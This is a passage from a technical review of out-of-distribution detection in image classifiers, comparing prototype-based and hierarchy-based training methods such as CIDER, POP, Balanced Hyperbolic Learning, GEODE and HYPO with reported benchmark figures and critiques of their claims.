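Under full neural collapse, blending already shortens a feature. If all class means lie at distance $m$ from the overall mean and an angle $\theta$ apart, a blend with shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ lies at a distance $r$ given by

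$$r^2 = m^2\left[1-2\lambda(1-\lambda)(1-\cos\theta)\right].$$

With a hundred classes, a fox image embedded halfway between the cat and dog means is only 70% as far from the overall mean as a typical cat or dog. A fox embedded two thirds of the way from the cat mean to the dog mean is 74% as far. It lies about 27° from the dog mean, so a detector with a 35° threshold would accept it, but a detector that measures distance from the overall mean could still reject it. CIDER discards this distance by scaling every embedding to length one. Both detectors would accept a fox embedded exactly at the dog mean, because it matches a typical dog in both direction and distance.

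(The published formulas scale the blend to length one before they measure its distance from the mean, which would remove most of the difference in length. The actual code may do this differently.)

Wang and colleagues follow the OpenOOD protocol and report only near-OOD results in their main comparison. The next table shows BootOOD's AUROC with the best scoring function for each training set and with MSP for all of them. It also lists the best result that Zhang and colleagues report without using real OOD images in training.

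| Training classes | CIDER | Best in OpenOOD paper | BootOOD, best score | BootOOD, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.71% | 92.68% (RotPred) | 92.40% | 89.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.10% | 81.05% (maximum logit) | 83.09% | 82.31% |
| ImageNet-200 | 80.58% | 84.13% (RegMixup with MSP) | 84.16% | 84.16% |

RotPred also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. The maximum logit is the classifier's largest output before it converts outputs to probabilities. RegMixup trains on blends of images as well as on the originals.

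BootOOD leads most clearly on CIFAR-100, where it is 2 points ahead. On CIFAR-10, RotPred's result is slightly higher than BootOOD's, although Wang and colleagues say that BootOOD beats every method trained without outlier data. On ImageNet-200, BootOOD and RegMixup are effectively tied.

BootOOD performs best with feature length as its score on CIFAR-10, the entropy of the class probabilities on CIFAR-100 and MSP on ImageNet-200. Wang and colleagues say they chose each score using only ID validation images, but such images can't be used to measure how well a score rejects OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100, feature length had an AUROC of 43.09%, worse than chance, even though the method trains the network to give artificial OOD inputs shorter features. With MSP on every dataset, BootOOD improves on ordinary training by 1 to 2 points, and its CIFAR-10 result falls below CIDER's.

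Some of the paper's baseline figures also look unreliable. It lists an AUROC of 74.41% for NPOS on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which is probably a copying error. Its figure for CIDER on ImageNet-200, 80.72%, is close to Zhang and colleagues' 80.58%.

### The best results without outlier data

On ImageNet-1K, the best near-OOD result in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is 82.16%, 13 points better than CIDER's. It combines AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image, with ASH, which removes a large share of the network's activations at test time. Neither method uses prototypes. The same combination reaches 96.05% on far-OOD inputs, 4 points better than CIDER.

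Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on a separate collection of real OOD images, has a higher average near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, at 88.30%. This figure conflicts with Wang and colleagues' claim that BootOOD beats outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. The average is also misleading, because in the benchmark's breakdown outlier exposure reaches 99.89% on TinyImageNet, whose images resemble its training outliers, but only 76.70% on CIFAR-10, below the 78.47% that MSP reaches without outliers.

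Larger pretrained models improve detection more than any of these training losses. Fort and colleagues' 96% for detecting CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 as the known classes came from a pretrained vision transformer. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on DINOv2 features outperformed a fully supervised transformer of the same size in every OOD test. These models have learned from far more images than a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, possibly including images from many of the classes treated as unfamiliar, so their results don't show which training loss is best for a small network.

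## Experiments that let related classes stay close together

CIDER may be worse at detecting near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100 because it trains towards a simplex arrangement, which places all classes equally far apart, however similar they are. To reach that arrangement, the network has to rely on the features that distinguish cats from dogs, for example, and give less weight to the fur, ears and four legs they share.

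This explanation makes two claims. The first is that equal spacing removes similarities between classes that would help the network place a new one. The second is that training only rewards features that separate the known classes, so the distinctive features of a new class may be missing from the embedding.

Suppose the embedding of each animal is an equal mix of a shared "animal" direction and a direction of its own. Cats and dogs are then 60° apart, and a fox with its own direction is also 60° from both. If the network has no feature for what makes a fox different, only the animal part remains and the fox is 45° from both. If cats and dogs instead share no direction and are at right angles, the fox's position depends on which cat-like or dog-like features it has, and it could land right on the dog prototype.

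*Class Geometry as Supervision for Sample-Efficient Open-World Detection* (2026) argues that if a network learns each prototype independently, similar classes may end up separated arbitrarily, which makes the distance to the nearest prototype a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar.

On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence from ordinary cross-entropy training detects near-OOD inputs better than CIDER does, although both training methods have the same ideal layout. Lost similarity between related classes could still explain the difference if CIDER gets closer to that layout in practice, as it does on CIFAR-10.

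The hypothesis also conflicts with the argument for dispersion, under which keeping cats and dogs close together should make foxes harder to detect. Training with related classes close together therefore tests both ideas.

### Class hierarchies in hyperbolic space

*Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) arranges the prototypes to match a tree of classes. CIFAR-100 comes with such a tree, which groups classes into superclasses. Leopards and tigers are two steps apart because both are large carnivores, while leopards and pickup trucks are four steps apart because the path between them goes through the root.

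Trees fit well in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows with depth. Kasarla and colleagues use the Poincaré ball, which consists of all points of length less than one. The distance between two points is

$$d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\cosh^{-1}\!\left(1+\frac{2\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2)(1-\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert^2)}\right).$$

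The denominator shrinks near the edge of the ball, so distances there become very large. Two points at right angles are 1.68 apart if each has length 0.5, and 5.20 apart if each has length 0.9. The path through the centre is 2.20 long in the first case and 5.89 in the second, so the detour adds relatively little for points near the edge. This resembles a tree, where the path between two leaves runs through a common ancestor.

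Their method, Balanced Hyperbolic Learning, has four steps.

1. Place every class and superclass in a 64-dimensional ball.
2. Move these points by gradient descent until the distances between them match the tree.
3. Freeze the points and use those for the classes as prototypes.
4. Train the network with cross-entropy, using the negative distance to each prototype as the output for that class.

Step 2 minimises two losses. The distortion loss adds up the relative errors over all pairs of points,

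$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{|d(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}_j)-d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)|}{d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)}.$$

(The published formula omits the absolute value, so minimising it as printed would shrink every distance to zero.) Placing leopard and tiger 3 units apart instead of 2 is a 50% error, while placing leopard and pickup truck 3 units apart instead of 4 is a 25% error.

The balancing loss penalises points at the same level of the tree for being at different distances from the centre. Without it, classes in small branches end up closer to the centre. Kasarla and colleagues find that OOD inputs also tend to land near the centre, so these inputs would often be close to one of those classes. When all the classes are equally far from the centre, an input at the centre is equally far from each class and gets low confidence.

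Existing detection scores need little change. Softmax confidence uses the negative distances as the classifier's outputs, and the KNN score uses the network's ordinary features. Unlike CIDER, the method uses a class hierarchy, measures distance in hyperbolic space during training, and keeps the length of the embedding as a signal. Each of these differences could affect detection.

### Comparison with CIDER and PALM

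Kasarla and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-100, using the KNN score and public pretrained models for CIDER and PALM.

| Method | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 43.24% | 86.18% | 75.43% |
| PALM | 38.27% | 87.76% | 78.96% |
| Balanced Hyperbolic Learning | 35.83% | 89.45% | 78.50% |

Their method does best on far-OOD inputs and matches PALM on near-OOD inputs. It beats CIDER by 3 points on near-OOD inputs, which fits the hypothesis, but PALM beats CIDER by about as much without a hierarchy. PALM's several prototypes per class allow for differences within a class, but its losses don't use any information about which classes are related.

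The method also has almost no near-OOD advantage over ordinary cross-entropy training. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 78.45% to 78.84% with the KNN score and from 77.48% to 78.01% with softmax confidence, but it fell for five of the 13 scores tested. The cross-entropy network had the best near-OOD result, at 79.08%. FPR95 averaged over the benchmark improved for all 13 scores, so the main gains on CIFAR-100 must be on far-OOD inputs, which is the opposite of what we would expect from losing the similarity between related classes.

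Two other experiments are more favourable. On ImageNet-100, where the tree has six levels, near-OOD AUROC with the KNN score rose from 81.11% to 87.86%, while overall AUROC fell slightly. The near-OOD gain is smaller, but still substantial, at 3.3 points when each network is evaluated with its best score. A deeper tree contains more information about which classes are alike, so a larger gain on ImageNet-100 makes sense.

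The other experiment used half of the CIFAR-100 classes for training and the other half as OOD inputs, with results averaged over five splits. Many held-out classes have close relatives among the known ones, such as a leopard when the network knows tigers. AUROC on the held-out classes was 82.55%, against 77.83% for a cross-entropy network. The gain on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the other near-OOD datasets, comes to less than 1 point if the reported average weights all three datasets equally. This is the paper's best evidence that preserving similarity between classes helps detection, because the gain is largest where the unfamiliar classes fit best into the known tree. But the cross-entropy network used neither the hierarchy nor hyperbolic space, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

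Kasarla and colleagues also recorded which known class the network chose for each held-out image. Its choices were closer in the tree to the image's true class than the cross-entropy network's were, so the new layout preserved similarity. This helps describe an unfamiliar animal as "something like a wolf", but it doesn't by itself help a detector reject the animal.

### Whether the hierarchy causes the gains

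In an ablation on CIFAR-100, Kasarla and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. Hyperbolic prototypes with no hierarchy already improved FPR95 for four of five scores, and they report further gains from the distortion and balancing losses. Some of the improvement therefore comes from using hyperbolic space rather than from the relationships between classes.

Their comparison with older ways of embedding the same tree is harder to reconcile with lost similarity between classes. All three results in that comparison use softmax confidence on CIFAR-100.

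| Embedding of the tree | Distortion | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré embeddings | 0.714 | 61.2% | 50.50% | 83.48% |
| Hyperbolic entailment cones | 0.172 | 52.1% | 53.18% | 81.92% |
| Balanced Hyperbolic Learning | 0.026 | 73.4% | 49.46% | 82.43% |

The embedding that matches the tree worst has the highest AUROC. A rough match may be enough, since reproducing class similarity more faithfully went with better classification but did not improve detection.

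The results also depend heavily on the curvature of the space. FPR95 with softmax confidence was 49.46% at a curvature of 1, but 74.99% at 0.75 and 82.31% at 1.5. At all four tested values other than 1, both overall and near-OOD AUROC were below the cross-entropy baseline. The tree was the same each time, so the hierarchy can't be enough on its own.

*Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) also adds a label hierarchy, using hyperbolic space, and reports better classification and OOD detection. It notes the same limitation, that a missing or inaccurate hierarchy could be a problem.

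### Prototypical Outlier Proxy

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the hierarchy but uses an ordinary hypersphere. Its method, POP, fixes the classifier's weight vectors before training and uses them as prototypes. The distance $d$ between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor in the hierarchy, and their prototypes have cosine $1/(1+d)$. In CIFAR-10, cats and horses have distance 2, so their prototypes are 70.5° apart. Prototypes of classes at the maximum distance, 3, are 75.5° apart.

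POP then adds prototypes that belong to no class, called outlier proxies, to represent unknown classes. It adds two for CIFAR-10, at distance 4 (78.5°) from every class prototype and from each other, and 60 for CIFAR-100. No training image belongs to a proxy, so training only pushes known images away from the proxies.

The proxies don't seem to cover the regions between closely related classes, although Gong and colleagues describe them as covering the regions between classes. If two animal classes have prototypes 60° apart, a fox that falls halfway between them is 30° from each prototype and about 77° from either proxy. The proxies are more relevant to inputs that don't resemble any particular class.

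The training loss also penalises some mistakes more than others. If the network misclassifies an image, the loss subtracts $d/(1+d)$ from the image's cosine with its correct prototype. It therefore penalises confusing a ship with a deer more than confusing a horse with a deer. At test time, POP's score is the length of the feature vector multiplied by its largest cosine with a prototype.

The next table averages their AUROCs by type of OOD input. MSP and KNN use an ordinary cross-entropy network.

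| Training classes | Kind | POP | MSP | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 93.3% | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 97.5% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 79.6% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 86.2% | 77.6% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 82.5% | 82.9% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 92.9% | 90.0% | 88.9% |

POP achieved a large near-OOD gain on CIFAR-10 using a layout with narrower angles than CIDER's, which is evidence against the idea that near-OOD detection needs the widest possible spacing. But on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, POP is slightly worse than MSP on near-OOD inputs and clearly better on far-OOD inputs, much like CIDER on the shared benchmark. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 images, POP's AUROC was 76.74%, against 78.54% for MSP. Keeping related classes close therefore did not fix near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100, which is the most important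 case for the hypothesis.

### Separating the hierarchy from the proxies

Gong and colleagues tested the parts of POP in an ablation where every network used prototypes placed by the hierarchy. The AUROCs are averages over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical prototypes only | 92.75% | 79.94% |
| With the hierarchical loss | 92.72% | 81.10% |
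| With proxies | 93.67% | 81.62% |
| With both | 94.69% | 84.00% |

On CIFAR-100, hierarchical prototypes alone did slightly worse than an ordinary classifier scored by its largest output, which averaged 80.65%. The proxies and the hierarchical loss each added between 1 and 2 points, and together they added 4. (The full method's CIFAR-10 result here is 1.4 points lower than in the main comparison, which the paper doesn't explain.)

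A small experiment with three classes also suggests that the proxies matter more than the hierarchy. An ordinary network was about 60% confident at the point where the three classes met. Placing prototypes by the hierarchy didn't change that confidence, but adding one proxy lowered it to about 30%.

Another comparison seems to strongly support the lost-similarity hypothesis. When Gong and colleagues replaced the hierarchical prototypes with random ones at right angles to each other, average AUROC fell from 96.09% to 90.48% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.00% to 74.44% on CIFAR-100. This is close to a direct test of the hypothesis because it replaces unequal spacing with equal spacing.

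Lost similarity may not have caused the whole drop. The random version's 74.44% is below the 78.52% of MSP on an ordinary network, whereas DHE, which used fixed, equally spaced prototypes, performed about as well as CIDER. Settings tuned for the hierarchy may have lowered the random version's score. Changing one constant in POP's loss moved its CIFAR-100 result between 79.9% and 84.0%, and Gong and colleagues don't report retuning it for random prototypes.

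Replacing POP's prototypes with random ones also widened the angles between them. POP's CIFAR-100 prototypes are at most 80.4° apart, while the random ones are 90° apart. A control with equally spaced prototypes about 75° or 80° apart would show whether the similarities between classes matter or only the narrower angles. The averages combine four far-OOD datasets with two near-OOD ones, so they don't show whether the drop occurred on near-OOD or far-OOD data.

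### Keeping features outside the class subspace

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, examine the detail that networks lose when trained on single-domain data, where all the images come from one kind of source, such as tissue slides, satellite photographs or pictures of food. For example, a network trained to distinguish six kinds of colon tissue may lose the features that identify an image as tissue, because every training image has them and they don't help tell the classes apart.

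The means of $C$ classes, measured from the overall mean, span at most $C-1$ dimensions, which Yang and colleagues call the class subspace. They use the effective rank to measure how far the features spread beyond it:

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th main direction. Features spread equally over five directions have an effective rank of 5. For the colon network, which has 2,048 features and six classes, the effective rank was only 5.2.

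They illustrate the cause with a linear model. Suppose an input is $\pm\mathbf{a}$, depending on its class, plus variation unrelated to the class. The weights that minimise classification error plus a penalty on their size are zero in every direction except $\mathbf{a}$. An unfamiliar input that differs from a familiar one only in other directions then gets the same features, so no distance score computed from those features can detect it.

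Their remedy, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2 as a frozen teacher.

1. Pass each training image $x$ through the teacher to get its features $u(x)$.
2. Subtract the overall mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and remove the part that lies in the teacher's own class subspace, leaving the residual $(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P})(u(x)-\boldsymbol\mu)$, where $\mathbf{P}$ projects onto that subspace.
3. Train the new network, the student, to classify the image and to predict the direction of this residual from its own features.
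4. Discard the teacher and the part of the student that predicts the residual.

The following results use a ResNet-50 student and the Mahalanobis score, and are averages over eight datasets. FPR95 here has the reversed meaning that Zhang and colleagues use, so it measures how often ID inputs are wrongly rejected.

| Network | FPR95, other domains | FPR95, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 25.55% | 70.12% |
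| SupCon | 32.02% | 80.76% |
| Teacher-guided | 13.94% | 59.07% |
| DINOv2 teacher alone | 1.09% | 81.21% |

Held-out classes from the same domain are near-OOD, and the 11-point improvement on them is some of the best evidence for lost detail. Their AUROC also rose, from 72.35% to 77.57%. But the near-OOD benefit depends a lot on how the detector measures distance. With the KNN score, FPR95 on held-out classes fell by only 1.9 points, to 68.39%, and SupCon did better at 64.68%.

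The gains could also come from what DINOv2 learned from its much larger image collection, rather than from keeping features outside the class subspace. Yang and colleagues don't compare the residual with the teacher's complete features, which would help separate these explanations. One of their experiments partly addresses this by fine-tuning a DINOv2 network of the same size as the teacher, so the student started with the teacher's knowledge. Teacher guidance still reduced Mahalanobis FPR95 on held-out classes from 68.30% to 64.17%. This suggests that preventing the loss of existing features helps, though less than the ResNet-50 results imply.

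Teacher guidance keeps the cross-entropy loss and gives the network no information about which classes are alike. It therefore supports the explanation based on lost detail, but not the one based on lost similarity.

### GEODE

Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, leaves the arrangement of the classes to ordinary training and changes the length of artificial OOD features. To make one, GEODE takes the features of a batch of training images and shuffles each feature separately across the images. The result might have one number from a cat, the next from a truck and the next from a frog. The loss then penalises the squared difference between the length of the artificial feature and a target,

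$$t=s^2\,\alpha\,r_{\text{id}},$$

where $s$ is its cosine with the nearest class mean, $r_{\text{id}}$ is the average length of ID features, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.2. If ID features have length 10, an artificial feature with $s=0.9$ has a target length of 1.62 and one with $s=0.3$ has a target of 0.18. The purpose is to shorten OOD features while disturbing the region around each class less, because the KNN score depends on distances there.

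The angle may rarely matter in practice. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, shuffled features had an average cosine of 0.096 with the nearest class mean. At that cosine, the target length is practically zero, at 0.2% of the in-distribution length.

Abrahao compares the adaptive target with a uniform target of zero on CIFAR-10's near-OOD datasets. Relative to ordinary training, the uniform target changed AUROC by +3.80 points with MSP and −0.30 with KNN. The adaptive target changed it by +1.39 and +0.47. Taking the angle into account helped KNN slightly but reduced the gain with MSP by more than half.

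The full CIFAR-10 method also includes a term that encourages longer ID features. It raised near-OOD AUROC from 88.03% to 90.30% with MSP but lowered it from 90.64% to 89.04% with KNN. Abrahao omits this term on the other datasets.

| Training classes | Kind | MSP, ordinary | MSP, GEODE | KNN, ordinary | KNN, GEODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 81.15% | 80.43% | 80.88% | 80.71% |
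| CIFAR-100 | far | 76.49% | 79.70% | 77.45% | 83.94% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.34% | 82.28% | 80.40% | 80.59% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.13% | 89.15% | 93.05% | 92.07% |

The CIFAR-100 networks all trained for 200 epochs. Abrahao writes that GEODE beats ordinary training at every matched number of epochs, but it is slightly behind in these near-OOD figures, which come from separate tables in the paper. At 400 epochs it was ahead by 0.16 points with MSP, less than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-200, GEODE did worse in three of the four comparisons, even though it trained for 200 epochs and the ordinary network for 90.

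GEODE therefore gives little support to the hypothesis. It clearly improves near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10, and those gains come from changing feature length, not from letting related classes stay close. BootOOD improved near-OOD detection in a similar way, and Wang and colleagues say it leaves the classifier's angles largely unchanged. Length could also explain some of the gains of Balanced Hyperbolic Learning and POP, because both use length in their scores.

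### Longer training and the position of near-OOD inputs

Abrahao found that training an ordinary classifier for longer improved near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100. AUROC with MSP rose from 80.25% after 100 epochs to 81.69% after 400, and KNN improved by 1.0 point. If equal spacing caused the near-OOD problem, detection should have got worse, because longer training moves the features closer to a simplex, in which all classes are equally spaced. Abrahao attributes the improvement to neural collapse but doesn't report a measure of it alongside these scores, so the networks may instead have learned better features.

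This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who call full neural collapse catastrophic for OOD detection. The training data may explain the difference. CIFAR-100 contains animals, vehicles, plants and furniture, so features that separate its classes also capture much of what distinguishes a new object, while features that separate six kinds of tissue capture far less. Lost detail could therefore be a serious problem for a medical classifier but a minor one for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100.

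Abrahao also measured where OOD inputs fall in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Near-OOD features had an average cosine of 0.719 with the nearest class mean, or about 44°, compared with 17° for training images. Far-OOD inputs were only slightly farther away, at 46°. For ten classes in a simplex, the midpoint between two classes is 48° from each, so the average near-OOD input is about as far from the nearest class as the gap argument requires. The near-OOD figure is an average, so some of these inputs may lie well inside a known cluster.

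*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) suggests that such cases are common. It tracks how an image's representation changes from layer to layer and adds this information to existing detectors. Every detector's improvement was 1.8 to 6.0 times larger on far-OOD inputs than on near-OOD ones. Near-OOD images often followed the typical path of a plausible known class. If only the final layer discarded the detail that distinguishes a fox from a dog, using earlier layers should have helped more with near-OOD images. The network may never have learned to extract that detail.

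The weakness in near-OOD detection that lost similarity between classes is meant to explain may also be smaller than it first appears. CIDER's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 73.10% in the shared benchmark and 75.43% in Kasarla and colleagues' test, but 79.19% when Abrahao retrained it with the benchmark's code. That last result falls between Abrahao's two figures for the KNN score on an ordinary network trained for 100 epochs, 77.75% and 80.30%. All three CIDER networks were trained to space the classes equally, so some of the deficit must come from the training set-up.

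## Evidence from shifted images, object detection and time series

A cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs may also receive a pencil sketch of a dog, which it should still label "dog". Classifying known classes correctly in a new style or setting is called OOD generalisation. OOD detection instead requires the network to reject inputs from classes it wasn't trained on, such as foxes. If spreading the classes apart makes a network discard features, it could reduce accuracy on sketches even where it helps the network reject foxes.

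### Known classes in a new style

In *HYPO*, Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024) train for OOD generalisation with CIDER's two losses, which they call the variation loss and the separation loss. The prototypes are again moving averages, and the network gives each image the label of the nearest prototype. The training images come from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings. Dogs from every domain share one prototype, so the variation loss pulls painted and photographed dogs towards the same point.

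When HYPO is trained on several domains, the denominator of its variation loss also includes an image's similarity to images of other classes from its own domain. This pushes a painted dog away from painted elephants, which could otherwise have similar embeddings just because they are all paintings.

The main test, PACS, has 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains. Bai and colleagues train on three domains, test on the fourth, and average the results over the four possible test domains. The table compares HYPO's accuracy with that of ordinary cross-entropy training.

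| Test data | What changes | Ordinary training | HYPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product or real-world picture | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur, weather and similar corruptions | 88.3% | 90.6% |

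HYPO beats ordinary training on all five datasets, though five of the 18 rival methods did better than HYPO on VLCS. These results give no sign that tight, widely spaced classes reduce accuracy on images in a new style.

In an ablation on PACS, HYPO's accuracy without the separation loss was 87.2% instead of 88.0%, and it was lower in all four domains. The standard error of the 88.0% result is 0.4 points, so the difference could be chance. Even without the separation loss, HYPO was 1.7 points better than ordinary training, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the variation loss matters more in practice. The variation loss also pushes classes apart, so the ablation measures only the effect of extra separation.

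Accuracy in a new style doesn't show whether a detector would accept the same images. A sketch of a dog that lies 50° from the dog prototype and 80° from the cat prototype gets the right label, but a detector with a 35° threshold would reject it. Bai and colleagues report no detection scores for sketches of known classes or for unknown classes.

### The bound on variation between domains

HYPO comes with a theorem about variation, which is the largest difference between the embeddings of one class in two domains. Suppose the average cosine between training embeddings and their prototypes is at least $1-\epsilon$. Then, with high probability,

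$$\text{variation}\leq O\!\left(\epsilon^{1/3}+\text{a term for sample size}+\text{a term for network complexity}\right).$$

The proof has four steps.

1. If the training images are close to their prototypes on average, so are new images from the same domains. Their average cosine is at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is somewhat larger than $\epsilon$.
2. With $C$ classes and $E$ domains, all equally common, the average cosine for any one class in any one domain is at least $1-CE\gamma$. Otherwise the overall average would be too low.
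3. At most a share $2CE\gamma/\eta^2$ of that group can then lie farther than $\eta$ from the prototype.
4. Painted dogs and photographed dogs are therefore mostly near the same point, and so near each other. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the errors bounds the difference between them by $10(CE\gamma)^{1/3}$.

The theorem supports the idea that tight clusters reduce variation, but its bound is too loose to guarantee anything at the values Bai and colleagues measured. On PACS, $\epsilon$ was 0.06, which corresponds to an angle of about 20°. With seven classes and three training domains, the bound is at least 10.8, but the distance it bounds, which is between distributions of cosines, can't exceed 2.

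Separation between classes isn't part of this bound, but Bai and colleagues rely on it when they use an earlier result by Ye and colleagues to infer low error in a new domain from low variation across the training domains. That result assumes that features that separate the classes enough and vary little across the training domains also vary little across new domains. More separation makes this assumption easier to satisfy but doesn't lower the error bound. Once the classes are separate enough, the theory therefore gives no reason to prefer prototypes 90° apart to prototypes 75° apart.

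### Neural collapse and transfer to new classes

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, find that stronger neural collapse, in which features shrink onto evenly spaced class means, helps OOD detection but harms generalisation. This seems to contradict Bai and colleagues, but the two papers mean different things by generalisation. Harun and colleagues freeze a trained network, train a small classifier on its features to recognise new classes, such as 200 species of bird, and measure the error.

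In a VGG17 network trained on ImageNet-100, layers with more collapse tended to perform better at detection (correlation 0.77) and worse at generalisation (correlation −0.60). Later layers are usually more collapsed and more specialised for the training task, so these correlations alone don't show that collapse causes either effect.

Their method uses different layers for the two tasks.

1. The encoder produces features for learning new classes. An extra loss keeps these features spread out.
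2. A projector with two frozen layers transforms the features and scales them to length one.
3. A trainable classifier on top of the projector labels known classes and provides the detection score.

The extra loss in the encoder is an entropy regulariser. The entropy of the features falls without limit as each class shrinks to a point, so rewarding high entropy prevents collapse. Harun and colleagues estimate entropy from the distance between each normalised feature vector $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_n$ and its nearest neighbour in the batch, which gives the loss

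$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\neq n}\lVert\bar{\mathbf{z}}_n-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_i\rVert_2.$$

The loss ignores labels, so it pushes two similar dog images apart even though they belong to the same class.

Harun and colleagues' frozen projector has the opposite purpose. Its weight matrices are simplex arrangements whose size depends on the width of the layer, whereas in DHE the class prototypes themselves form the simplex. The classifier above the projector still learns where to put the classes.

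The next table gives averages over eight OOD datasets. Detection uses the energy score, which combines all of a classifier's outputs into one number.

| Network | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, encoder | FPR95, projector | New-class error, ordinary | New-class error, encoder | New-class error, projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 65.1% | 49.5% | 41.9% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.4% | 86.2% | 69.7% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 63.1% |
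| ViT-Tiny | 90.2% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 52.7% | 52.6% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the projector is better for detection and the encoder is better for learning new classes. The improvement over ordinary training is harder to interpret, partly because the ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 networks were no better than chance with this score. A detector that ignored the image would have an FPR95 of 95%. The method also replaces batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling activations, with group normalisation. In VGG17 this change reduced the error on new classes by 10.1 points, compared with 2.7 for the entropy regulariser.

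### Whether collapse explains the better detection

Replacing a trainable projector with the frozen one reduced VGG17's average FPR95 from 74.0% to 65.1%. Most of the gain came from birds, flowers and pets. On NINCO, which the shared benchmark treats as near-OOD for ImageNet, FPR95 fell by only 2.4 points, to 67.7%. ImageNet-R, another of the eight datasets, contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, possibly including some of the hundred known ones. If so, rejecting a drawing of a known class would count as a success, although HYPO is designed to label such images correctly.

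The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class separation. Harun and colleagues measure collapse in several ways, including NC1, the spread within classes relative to the spread between class means, and NC2, which measures how far the classifier's weight vectors are from a simplex. Lower values of both mean stronger collapse. The frozen projector lowered NC1 by 21% but NC2 by only 5%, so the arrangement of the classes hardly changed.

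Other versions of the VGG17 network show that stronger collapse by NC1 doesn't always mean better detection.

| Projector | NC1 | NC2 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.393 | 0.490 | 65.1% |
| Trainable instead of frozen | 0.498 | 0.515 | 74.0% |
| No entropy regulariser in the encoder | 0.260 | 0.636 | 67.5% |
| Twice as wide | 0.320 | 0.667 | 69.7% |
| One layer instead of two | 0.375 | 0.649 | 87.4% |

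The last three versions have a lower NC1 than the full method but detect OOD inputs less well. The full method has the lowest NC2, as expected if even spacing helps detection. But the trainable projector has the second-lowest NC2 and ranks only fourth on detection, so NC2 doesn't predict the detection ranking either.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that OOD detection gets worse when features are forced to be compact with CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each feature vector towards its class centre. The paper's own method normalises the features and applies Mahalanobis distance at several layers, with no compactness term.

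### How both findings about generalisation can hold

The tasks in HYPO and in Harun and colleagues' work require different features. To label a sketch of a dog, a network needs features that all dogs share, whatever the style, and pulling every dog's embedding towards one prototype encourages this. To learn to distinguish poodles from greyhounds later, a new classifier needs features that differ between dogs. If all dogs had the same embedding, no classifier could recover their breeds from it.

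Harun and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In VGG17, the projector's error on new classes was 24.5 points higher than the encoder's, but its error on known classes was lower, at 12.6% against 15.5%. HYPO also classifies known classes in the space that its losses make compact. But Harun and colleagues measured known-class error on ordinary test photographs, so their experiments don't repeat HYPO's test with sketches and paintings.

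Using different layers reduces the conflict but doesn't eliminate it. The frozen projector also made the VGG17 encoder collapse more than the trainable projector did, and the encoder's error on new classes rose from 39.4% to 41.9%.

The choice of layer also matters for distance-based detectors. Harun and colleagues found that detection worked better after the projector, while Sun and colleagues, using the KNN score, found that it worked better before the projection head. The energy score uses only the classifier's outputs, so it may miss details in the encoder that a distance score could use. Testing both scores at both layers of the same network would show how much of the disagreement comes from the score.

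*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between detection and generalisation, which it calls fundamental. Training with a higher softmax temperature compressed the features and improved detection with the NECO score, but the last layers generalised less well. HYPO's results suggest that the trade-off doesn't apply to every kind of generalisation, since accuracy on new styles improved as the clusters became tighter.

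### Object detection without a dispersion term

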